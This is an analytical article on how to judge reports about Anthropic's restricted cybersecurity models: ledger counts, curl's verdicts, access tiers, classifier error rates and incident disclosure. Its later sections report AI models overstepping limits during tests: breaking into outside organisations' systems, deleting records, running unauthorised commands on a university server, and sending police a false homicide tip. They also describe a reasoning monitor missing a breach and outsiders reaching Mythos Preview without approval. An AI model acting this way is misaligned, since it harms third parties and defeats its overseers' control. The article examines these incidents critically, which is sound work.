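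Anthropic may have given those maintainers more time, or it may have been late. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity counted ten findings in June that were still secret after the 90-day limit, so lateness is plausible. Some of the 204 may also be patched findings that Anthropic has since marked as duplicates, or recording errors. Anthropic does not say what makes an entry "fixed", and no public source settles the question.

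VulnCheck reported that Anthropic had recorded only 15 additional fixes since September. That figure is correct for the ledger, but the dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period. The ledger's slow growth is better evidence that Anthropic reveals findings slowly than that maintainers have stopped fixing them.

#### CVE numbers

Much of the gap between 442 and 230 probably comes from scope. Anthropic counts CVEs for findings in its ledger. VulnCheck also searches CVE records, GitHub advisories and changes to the Linux kernel for flaws it can attribute to Anthropic.

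In his first search, in April, Garrity found 75 CVE records that mentioned Anthropic, according to the Russian magazine Xakep, but 35 of them concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools and related integrations. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or others connected with the company, including the security firm Calif.io. Of those 40, 28 were for Firefox, and Garrity could tie only one of the 40 directly to Glasswing. Anthropic's public list in November had no CVE for Firefox itself, but it had one for NSS, a cryptography library that Firefox uses.

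Part of the gap may also come from delay and error. Anthropic named only 95 of its 230 CVEs in November, because the others were unpublished or belonged to findings still within their disclosure period. In June Garrity found that the ledger omitted CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised at launch. Anthropic had added it by November. Garrity also found in June that Anthropic had linked only 14 of the 27 fixed findings to a CVE, although all 27 had one. In September he counted 70 CVEs in Anthropic's separate CVE list and 82 in its main ledger.

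Nobody seems to have worked out how many of the 212 extra CVEs each explanation accounts for. VulnCheck's list is public, so a reader could compare it with Anthropic's line by line. Until someone does, 442 is the better estimate of how many published CVEs credit Anthropic, but it is weak evidence of how many came from Glasswing.

### Checking the critics

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and promotes its products at the end of its articles, as KIberblick points out. KIberblick's author runs a small AI bug-finding project. These interests are a reason to check both sets of claims, which is fairly easy because VulnCheck publishes its list.

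VulnCheck's counts are mostly accurate, but it drew some mistaken conclusions. The duplicates are repeats of Anthropic's own findings, but VulnCheck took their sharp rise as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the same bugs first. The 419 withdrawn entries are a better place to look for discoveries by others, because Anthropic withdraws a finding if the issue was already known, though it also withdraws findings for other reasons.

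VulnCheck also described all 7,349 ledger entries as "made public", though for most of them readers can see little more than a hash and a severity rating. It also suspected that a fault in the ledger inflated the number of findings marked "disclosed". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives that number as 5,087. The "disclosed" filter may include fixed findings, since the 4,866 reported and 217 fixed entries add up to 5,083, four fewer than that number.

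Press coverage introduced further errors. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) wrote that the 217 fixed findings were "less than 0.5%" of the total, but 217 of 37,966 candidates is 0.57%. It also wrote that 4,866 was almost 13% of 5,276, the number of entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals. In fact, 4,866 is 92% of those entries and 13% of all candidates. The first error is minor, but the second wrongly suggests that Anthropic failed to report most of the findings in its ledger.

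Attackers are known to have used two of the 442 CVEs, or 0.45%. VulnCheck took this low number as a sign that the flaws were of little use to attackers, but attackers use few vulnerabilities of any origin. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) cites about 200 known exploited flaws among roughly 95,000 CVEs assigned in 2026, or 0.2%. Its count of exploited flaws comes from CISA's list and VulnCheck uses its own, so the rates are only roughly comparable. Two cases are also too few to show that Anthropic's findings are more or less dangerous than average.

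### What curl's maintainers concluded

Outsiders can seldom see what a maintainer thought of each report, but with curl they can. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the maintainers were so overloaded that from 26 October they asked people to submit reports of low and medium severity in public. Each suspected vulnerability starts with the label ASSESS, and the team then gives it a severity or changes the label to NONE. Anyone can object to a verdict, and Stenberg invited people to do so in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026).

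On 5 November, Anthropic's free scanning service, OSS Scanner, sent curl 45 vulnerability reports, rating 44 low and one medium. VulnCheck cited an interim count of 19 rejections out of 34. Stenberg (2026) gave verdicts on all 45 in *curl on OSS-Scanner* on 18 November.

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
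| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

In the last case, the suggested patch would have created the vulnerability the report warned about. But only four of the 45 reports described no real problem, so most of the 19 rejected reports must have been about real bugs. Stenberg judged the reports high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

How these results compare with Anthropic's true-positive rate of 94.2% depends on what counts as a success. The figure for curl is 91% if any real bug counts, but 11% if only vulnerabilities do. Anthropic's rate includes bugs outside a project's security concerns, which seems to describe many of curl's 36. But Anthropic does not say how the outside firms treat a real bug with no effect on security, so it isn't clear which curl figure to compare with its rate.

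Another difference is that the firms get the more serious findings first, while OSS Scanner sent curl everything, without human review, and rated none of it above medium. Stenberg adds that curl has been getting stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the team might have confirmed more of the 45 a year earlier. He also notes that Anthropic does not seem to say which model the scanner uses.

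Curl is also an unusual project. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned 178,000 lines of its code and sent Stenberg the results. The model listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, and curl accepted one of them, at low severity. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開* (2026), a Japanese report on the scan. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than those tools had. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reported that others attributed the result to curl's robust security. Both explanations can be true, and neither helps much in predicting what Mythos would find in projects that nobody has scanned before.

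A direct comparison would need the firm's and the maintainer's verdicts on the same findings, and the rule used to choose those findings. In September, Garrity made a similar comparison of severity ratings. Among the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers usually give a rating only when they publish an advisory, so these findings are not typical of the rest, but the gap is too large to ignore.

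The curl results are more encouraging about repairs. By 18 November, 13 days after the email arrived, the team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems. Unlike most recipients of Anthropic's findings, these maintainers had asked for the reports and could handle them in public. Even so, Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

### Bugs that others found or fixed first

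A programme adds less protection when someone else would have found the same bug. In September Garrity identified 18 revealed findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. He had already seen several in June, including one in Temporal, a system for running automated workflows. He also cited an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic's report.

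Eighteen is probably an undercount of the overlap. It covers only findings that Anthropic has revealed, and leaves out bugs that someone else had found but not fixed by the time Anthropic reported them. It would also miss findings that Anthropic dropped before reporting because someone else had found them first.

Other people can also find a bug after an AI tool has found it. The developers of OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, wrote in their release notes that they had seen "a number of cases" in which AI tools identified a security bug and a different researcher later found it independently. They now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Stenberg thinks someone else would probably have reported the 45 curl findings if he had not asked Anthropic for them.

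This evidence weakens the case that Anthropic's findings depended on a restricted model. It is also a reason to report them quickly, because if other people can find a bug, attackers may find it while it waits in Anthropic's backlog. For each finding, a reader should ask whether the maintainer first learned of it from Anthropic. A patch made before Anthropic reported the bug should not count as a result of the programme, and by Anthropic's definition it should not be among the 629.

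### A check that takes an afternoon

A reader with basic computer skills can test a sample of the ledger in a few hours. The check covers only findings that Anthropic has revealed, so the results may not apply to those still secret.

1. **Archive the page.** Save the dashboard and the full ledger to a public web archive, and keep a copy of the checksum. Look for older archived copies, which will show when particular hashes first appeared.

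2. **Sample the entries.** Number the entries marked "fixed" and use a random-number generator to choose 30, so that neither Anthropic nor its critics have picked the examples. If one entry in ten were faulty, a sample of this size would miss all the faults only about 4% of the time. Separately, count the withdrawn and duplicate entries and compare the totals with the previous update.

3. **Verify the hashes.** Download each original document and compute its SHA-3-512 digest with a standard tool. Use the file exactly as downloaded, because a text editor may add a line break and change the digest. If the digest doesn't match, put the file into Anthropic's standard form and try again before concluding that something is wrong. Then look for the same hash in an older archived copy.

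4. **Match the identifiers.** Look up each CVE or GHSA in its own catalogue and check that it describes the same bug in the same project. Search by these numbers, because Anthropic's identifier for a bug can change. In June Garrity found the flaw in Ghost, a publishing system, under ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR, but by November Anthropic listed its CVE under ANT-2026-69D8H6RP.

5. **Look up the patch dates.** Find the fix in the project's release notes or code history, and compare its date with the date on which Anthropic says it reported the bug. The wolfSSL certificate flaw passes, since the fix came 13 days after the report. Do not rely on the ledger's reveal dates. Garrity found that they do not match the days on which findings actually appeared, because Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches.

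6. **Read the maintainer's verdict.** Look for a security advisory or a discussion in the project's issue tracker. For curl, a search for "ANT-2026" brings up the scanner's reports. Note whether the maintainer accepted the bug as a vulnerability, how severe they thought it was, and whether they already knew about it. If the ratings differ, use the maintainer's, as Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy generally does. If the maintainer has said nothing, record the verdict as unknown.

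## Judging what a report says about access

No public record shows who may use a restricted model, whereas anyone can look up a patch in an open-source project's code history. Readers therefore depend on the developer's own statements, a few partners' announcements and press reports. A report on access should answer seven questions, and the obvious figure to give for each has a weakness.

| Question | What to look for | How it can mislead |
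|---|---|---|
| Who got in? | Approved organisations and people, and how many used the model each month | An approved organisation may never use the model |
| By what criteria? | Written rules that an outsider could apply | A description of the members may not be the rule for selecting them |
| Who was refused, and why? | Applications and refusals by reason, country and tier | A programme that works by invitation has few applications to refuse |
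| How long did approval take? | Median days from application to first use, counting open applications | A target is not a result |
| What does each tier permit? | Permitted tasks, and how often safeguards block them anyway | Users may have permission for work that the model still refuses |
| What may partners say? | The text of the confidentiality clause | Partners who are free to speak may not want to criticise a supplier |
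| Did anyone get in without permission? | Each incident, with the dates it began, came to light and ended | Zero incidents may mean that nobody noticed one |

### Who got in

Glasswing began with roughly 50 organisations, 11 of which Anthropic named. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more, in over 15 countries. Many of these were vendors whose code other organisations rely on, and the group also included communications companies, hardware companies and infrastructure operators. Anthropic named none of the new organisations in its June post.

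The figure of 150 is the number of organisations offered access, each of which still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting it. Anthropic does not seem to have said since then how many did. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that Anthropic had already opened access to all of them. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, mentioned the security criteria, but the 200 in that headline is the sum of about 50 organisations that had the model and about 150 that might get it.

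An organisation with working access may also barely use it. Anthropic wrote in June that each member had begun using the model "at large scale" within weeks, but gave no figures. The October survey is the best public evidence of use. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), fewer than half of the organisations that answered the survey shared how many flaws they had patched, often because repairs were still under way. The implied 7% patch rate is therefore probably too low, because fewer partners reported patches than reported vulnerabilities.

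The number of organisations active each month and the share of the $100 million in credits they had spent would be better measures of use. Anthropic charges by the token, so it must already record both. Monthly figures would also show interruptions, which a membership total would not. For example, according to a notice on Anthropic's website, the US government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5 after its release in June.

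Glasswing is also no longer the only way to get access. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was offering the model's security abilities through other companies' products. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) announced a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which provides models and on-site engineers to people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. One company could belong to several of these schemes, so adding up their members would count it more than once. But a vendor's customers could benefit from the model without appearing in any total.

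### How Anthropic chose the members

Anthropic came closest to publishing a selection criterion for Glasswing in the June post. It wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

An outsider could not use this estimate as a rule. "Most" allows nearly half of the partners to fall below 100 million people, and Anthropic did not explain how it made the estimate. "Affect" could mean anything from stolen medical records to an hour without a website. The affected groups must also overlap, since 100 partners at 100 million people each would total 10 billion, more than the world's population. The estimate explains why Anthropic approached large vendors and infrastructure operators, but not why it chose one vendor over a competitor of similar size.

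Anthropic has been much more precise about its Cyber Verification Program, which absorbed Glasswing in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants, lists the evidence that each kind of organisation needs. For instance, a penetration-testing firm, which clients hire to attack their own systems, can qualify for review in the middle tier with any one of four credentials:

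- authority to issue CVE numbers
- full membership of FIRST, an association of incident-response teams
- a recent credit in a CVE record
- a recognised testing accreditation

A smaller firm without any of these can instead submit a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, proof of two certified testers and a sample of recent work. Anthropic warns that meeting the requirements does not guarantee approval, so readers can tell which applicants are ineligible but not which eligible ones will be approved.

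### What the three tiers permit

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divides the combined programme into three tiers. The targets below come from a later version of the help page.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
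| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids and flight software | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. It also warns that its safeguards may block work that a tier allows. A report should therefore state how often this happens, because a security team whose permitted work is repeatedly blocked has less access than its tier suggests.

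The number of members in a tier is a poor guide to how many people use the model. A member of the Defense tier could be one independent researcher or a whole company, since some plans give access to every employee with an account. Members can also apply to use the model on behalf of customers, who do not use it themselves.

Member counts for the Specialized Access tier will be especially hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Glasswing members move into the tier without new approval for the models they already use. Anthropic chose those members because their code was important. New applicants must show they are authorised to test critical systems, and Anthropic tells infrastructure operators that most of them do not need this tier for defensive work. If a later report gives a total for Specialized Access,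 readers should ask how many members came from Glasswing.

### Refusals and waiting times

Anthropic does not seem to have published the number of applications, approvals or refusals for either programme, but an early October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons for refusal. The company considered the kind of work an organisation did, whether its identity could be verified, how much access it wanted, and whether a government could force it to hand over that access. The company was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. The later version omits the list, so rejected applicants now have less information about why they might have been refused.

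The US government helps review every new applicant for Specialized Access. Anthropic has not explained whether officials can veto an applicant or only advise. This matters most to organisations outside the United States. A report could clarify the government's role without naming anyone by stating how many refusals followed a government objection.

Refusal rates depend on what the developer counts. Suppose 100 organisations apply for Red Team Access, 40 get it, 40 get only Defense Access and 20 get nothing. The developer could truthfully report a refusal rate of either 60% or 20%. Rejected applicants can also try again after seven days, so one organisation could account for several refusals. For Glasswing, a refusal rate would have meant little, because the launch announcement gave only open-source maintainers a way to apply.

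The published waiting times are targets, and Anthropic acknowledges that Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand, though it doesn't say how much longer. Customers who reach the Mythos models through a cloud company get them about five business days after approval, so even someone approved in two days can wait a week or more to use the model. If Anthropic counted the Glasswing members as instant approvals, the median wait would fall even though no applicant had waited less.

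### What partners may say

Until Anthropic loosened its terms in May, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. According to Quartz's summary of a Reuters report, the new terms also let partners reveal that they belonged to Glasswing and share tools, advice and code, as long as they followed the usual rules of responsible disclosure.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, had objected to the restrictions in a letter to Dario Amodei. "No entity should be contractually restricted from warning others," he wrote, and he encouraged OpenAI and other competitors to take the same approach. His letter cannot have started the change, because partners began receiving the new terms the week before he sent it. But others had also been pressing Anthropic, so outside pressure may still have contributed.

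In ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, a spokesperson said there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, but that Anthropic had built confidentiality protections into the contracts at the partners' request. This is plausible, since a company has good reason to stop others from revealing its unpatched flaws, but it is less obvious why it would ask for a rule against revealing its own. The partners may have thought a mutual clause was the simplest way to protect everyone, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the contracts.

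Such terms change what readers can infer from a partner's silence. Under the old terms, partners had to keep quiet whether their results were excellent or poor, so readers could learn nothing about the results from their silence. Some findings apparently got out anyway, since Quartz had reported that they were reaching community and regional banks outside the programme. Under the new terms, silence is weak evidence of poor results, though a partner may be waiting for a patch.

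The published results are still unlikely to be typical. Palo Alto Networks and Mozilla both said Mythos found more flaws than their normal methods could. A partner disappointed by the model has less reason to say so, particularly while Anthropic controls its access. It is also unclear whether partners may criticise the model itself. ITPro's summary suggests that they may publish flaws in the model, but the terms Reuters described concern flaws the model finds in other software.

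Some confidentiality remained after the May change. Zafran, a security company in the Cyber Verification Program, writes that its access comes with confidentiality requirements from Anthropic. Publishing the standard confidentiality clause would not reveal any vulnerabilities, and it would show whether members of the merged programme may speak as freely as Glasswing partners could after May.

### Access without permission

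Unapproved users reportedly had access to Claude Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg first reported this on 21 April, two weeks after the launch. The Next Web, summarising Bloomberg, described a small group that used a private Discord channel to gather information about unreleased AI models. Its members apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for earlier models. Fortune (2026) added that one member was an Anthropic contractor, and that the guess drew on information hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

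The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is strong evidence that it had access to the model. It had reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and could still use it when the story appeared.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. In CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company said it had found no breach beyond the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that the access restriction held, because the restriction fails whenever an unapproved person can use the model, even through a vendor's systems.

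The public therefore learned of the access from a news organisation, and Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating. A search for the investigation's outcome found only reports from April, though Anthropic may have described it in a less prominent document. It remains unclear how many people used the model, when Anthropic first noticed and when it shut them out. Outsiders also can't confirm that the group attacked nobody, because the evidence would be in logs they can't see.

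A programme report should cover each of these points, because two weeks of regular use and a single successful login would look the same in a bare count of incidents.

### Whether to name the partners

Anthropic named 11 of about 200 organisations in its two membership announcements. It has mentioned a few others, such as Cloudflare, when describing results. Some members have disclosed their own membership, including the telecoms group BT (Telecompaper, *BT becomes first UK member of Anthropic's Project Glasswing*) and the security vendor BeyondTrust (*Joining Project Glasswing*). Newspapers have identified public bodies. Tech Brew listed the Pentagon, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, and SiliconANGLE cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. A list compiled from these sources will over-represent companies that benefit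 from publicity and under-represent others, such as water utilities.

The main reason to publish members' names is accountability. Members get a tool that their competitors lack, and outsiders can question the choice of members only if they know who they are. For example, three of the 11 named partners, Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models. Their software is important enough to justify including them, but readers should be able to know about the commercial connection. Publishing names would also let customers ask a supplier what it had found and fixed.

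Defenders outside the programme have an interest too. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* argues that the best security tools should not go only to organisations with large budgets and staffs. The foundation, a launch partner, makes this argument in support of Glasswing, but it also applies to everyone Glasswing left out. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need tools of this kind, so 200 members would be at most about 0.1% of them. If an excluded organisation knew who the members were, it could at least ask one that runs the same software to warn it about serious flaws.

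The argument against naming partners is that it could make them targets, as some of them feared. An attacker who learns that an organisation belongs to Glasswing can infer that it may hold a list of unpatched flaws in its own systems. This adds little to the danger for Apple or Microsoft, which attackers already have strong reasons to target. It could add much more for a hospital group or a water company with a small security team.

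A sensible default would be to name software vendors, let infrastructure operators stay anonymous, and give totals by sector and region for members that aren't named. Anthropic could ask all members for permission to name them, then publish how many refused.

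## Judging what a report says about safeguards and misuse

Besides admitting the right organisations, the developer of a restricted model has to stop approved users, and anyone who gets in without approval, from doing harm with it. The easiest numbers to publish are counts of blocked requests and closed accounts, but both grow with the number of users and are weak evidence of how much misuse got through.

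### Catch rates and false alarms

A classifier typically gives each request a score and blocks those above a cut-off that the developer sets. Lowering the cut-off catches more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate ones. A developer could catch every harmful request by blocking everything, so a catch rate means little unless the report also gives the share of legitimate requests that the classifier blocks at the same cut-off.

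In an invented example, users send a million harmless requests and 50 harmful ones. A classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests and catches 90% of the harmful ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful requests | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| All requests | 10,045 | 990,005 | 1,000,050 |

The developer could truthfully announce that it had blocked more than 10,000 requests, but only one in 223 of those was harmful. The classifier may still be good. If the developer improved it so that it wrongly blocked only 0.1% of harmless requests, the total would fall to 1,045 with no change in protection. A reader who followed only the total might wrongly conclude that misuse had fallen sharply.

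The five harmful requests that got through are the hardest to count, because the developer doesn't know which they are. If it checked 10,000 of the allowed requests at random, it would miss all five about 95% of the time. It can instead send harmful test requests and count how many the classifier catches, but the accuracy of the result depends on how closely those tests resemble what attackers send.

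A restricted security programme needs a separate error rate for its approved users, because penetration testers routinely ask for working exploits and ordinary customers seldom do.

In a reply about biology safeguards that thezvi reprinted, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that missing very few dangerous requests means "having significant false positives", enough that competitors advertise their more permissive models. The admission is believable because it could drive customers away, but Amodei gave no rates. Rates for earlier models would be a poor substitute. According to the radio station WDBO, Anthropic says the safeguards on those models mainly aimed to stop novices from recreating known bioweapons, while those on newer models such as Claude Fable 5 restrict a wide range of research questions that could serve good or bad ends.

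### What a clean test result rules out

Suppose outside testers make 300 attempts to get harmful help from a model and all of them fail. If the safeguards really fail in a share *p* of such attempts, the probability of this result is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%, but they can't claim it is zero. At a rate of 1%, someone who made 1,000 attempts would succeed about ten times. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

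The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real attempts. Three hundred rewordings of the same request amount to little more than one trial, and a determined attacker learns from each failure. A report should therefore describe the testers' skill, what they knew about the safeguards, how long they worked and how soon they first succeeded.

The number of hours spent on testing measures only effort. *US government suspends access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Delante, stated that Fable 5 went through "thousands of hours" of testing with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and independent experts, and that the tests proved it had the most robust safety architecture of any commercial model. Thousands of hours without a serious failure would be impressive, but the same phrase would fit testing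 that found dozens of failures, all since repaired. Testers also can't show that one model is the most robust unless they put similar effort into testing its rivals. The article also reports that Anthropic warned against recalling models over "minor, non-universal vulnerabilities", which suggests that somebody had found at least one weakness.

Anthropic has been more specific about how its safeguards would have handled real failures. In 2026 its models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests that Anthropic ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic (2026) later checked which safeguards would have stopped the three breaches it had studied most closely. Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that screen autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads the models' written reasoning afterwards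 would have missed the breach that Anthropic considered the most worrying, which was by Claude Mythos 5.

This account is more informative because it states the denominator and includes the miss. But it covers only three breaches. Even if they were a random sample and all had been blocked, the true success rate could still be as low as 37%, at the same 95% confidence.

### Use that the safeguards do not cover

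A catch rate applies only to the requests that a classifier screens. If a classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests it screens but covers only 95% of use, it catches 85.5% overall when misuse is spread evenly across all use. It catches less if people who want to misuse the model find the uncovered 5%.

Anthropic discovered a gap of this kind in 2026 and disclosed it that August in its second risk report. The Next Web reported that 133 million chats with contractors had run without the company's biology filters. The blog ai.rud.is reported in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the gap lasted eleven months. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. To judge that, a reader would want to know how many of the chats touched on dangerous biology, which matters far more than the total number.

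The disclosure was unusually frank in other respects. Anthropic wrote that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", because in the February report it had overlooked the platforms where the contractors worked. Such ratings are hard to use unless the developer attaches a probability to each, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether the estimate doubled or grew a hundredfold.

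For a restricted programme, the developer should state what share of use it monitors through each access route, including cloud companies and other vendors' products. It should also say whether monitoring can stop a request or only flag it later. How long it keeps records also matters. Delante describes a mandatory 30-day retention period for users' data on Fable 5. If Anthropic deletes the data after that, investigators who first hear of a problem in the third month may have little left to examine.

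### Misuse cases without a total

Anthropic's September threat-intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud, surveillance and attempts to develop weapons. The offenders used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic reported no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on a model's answers).

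The lack of reported misuse is reassuring, but it has several possible explanations. The safeguards may have worked, or there may have been little misuse to find because only approved partners could use a Mythos-class model until June. Anthropic may also have missed some. Nor does a lack of reported misuse mean there were no unauthorised users. An unapproved group reportedly used Mythos Preview in April but apparently attacked nobody.

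Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse* (2026) counted five cases involving biology and six involving conventional weapons. Readers can't calculate a rate of misuse from these numbers, and a rise in the next report could mean only that Anthropic had hired more investigators or written up more of their work.

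The total number of accounts closed does not show how much misuse occurred, because one offender may open hundreds of accounts and a developer may close some by mistake. Readers would learn more from the number of separate offenders, how many came back, and how many accounts the developer restored on appeal. For a programme of about 200 organisations, the number of members suspended and the share of members whose activity the developer had reviewed would be even more useful.

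The individual cases are more useful for judging speed. In one, an attacker used a stolen access key for roughly three weeks to attack further organisations. In another, an attacker went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An attacker can do most of the damage on the first day, so a developer that detects misuse within a week may still be too slow to prevent it.

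Many tests in system cards do not measure safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the Mythos 5 card included two benchmarks of how well models find new vulnerabilities. Readers can use these to judge how much the safeguards matter, but not how well they work. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the breaches, although earlier cards had described milder forms.

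### How quickly developers found and disclosed their own incidents

The incidents below all happened during developers' own tests or training, so they are not evidence that Glasswing partners misused anything. They are still the best public evidence of how soon a developer notices a serious problem and whom it tells. Most of the OpenAI dates come from the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage. The dates of the false police tip come from the Philadelphia police.

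| Incident (2026) | Happened | Developer found it | Told those affected | Told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew | 21 July |
| Claude models broke into three organisations | April onwards | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | August or early September | By 9 September | 9 September |
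| Claude sent police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

Anthropic disclosed each of its incidents fairly quickly after finding it, but took far longer to find them. The first breaches went unnoticed for roughly three months, the January breach for at least six months, and the police tip for 72 days.

These delays probably understate the problem because they leave out incidents that nobody has found, just as Anthropic's two-week average for patches seemed to leave out unfixed bugs. The longest known delay doubled when the January breach became known.

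#### The July breaches

Anthropic began looking for breaches on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure, and had identified all three by the next day. The evidence had been in its records since April. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything, so the public might never have heard about the breaches if Anthropic had not searched. That counts in favour of its candour, though it might not have searched if OpenAI had not disclosed its failure first.

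Anthropic stated that it had checked 141,006 test runs and that six of them led to breaches, or about one in 23,500. This is not the rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it can, because that rate should count only runs whose internet connection was actually open. The first search also missed some runs that had access, including the January one.

A second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found all four known breaches but no others as bad or worse. Finding all four does not prove that the search would catch every such incident. Even if the four were a random sample, which is a generous assumption, a search that misses half of all such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic's count also leaves out an incident that the AI Security Institute reported from its own testing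 of Mythos 5. Anthropic planned to assess that incident separately.

#### How the account changed

In July Anthropic described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend. Its partner's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet, but the models had been told it was not and appeared to believe they were attacking a simulation. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic, partly because its newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real.

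By 9 September the company had changed its mind. It found that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and it regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed. When researchers reran the newest model from earlier points in its transcript, it usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck. The September account also mentioned that Claude Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to one of the organisations, which the July post had left out.

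Because Anthropic published within six days, it got some things wrong. It correctly reported the dates, the number of organisations and the missing internet restriction. Its mistakes were mainly in the explanation, which was also the part most favourable to the company. A developer in a hurry could publish the facts first and add the explanation once it has done the analysis.

The early explanation also reached Congress. According to thezvi's summary, critics objected to a letter, which Anthropic later walked back, attributing the incidents to the faulty set-up instead of misaligned goals. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), members of Congress complained that Anthropic had withheld information they had requested. They wanted a complete timeline, a publication date and the full findings of an outside review.

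#### The October disclosures

On 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic described four kinds of less serious misbehaviour, including some cases that involved its restricted models. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reported that Mythos Preview had run commands on a university's server without permission, and that Mythos 5 had accessed public data that normally costs money. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact.

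The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller public model, during an automated test on randomly chosen websites. The police website's spam filter stopped it before it reached investigators. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), the police said Anthropic told them on 7 October and was planning to publish a report. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reported that the police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip, but it then took nine days to tell them.

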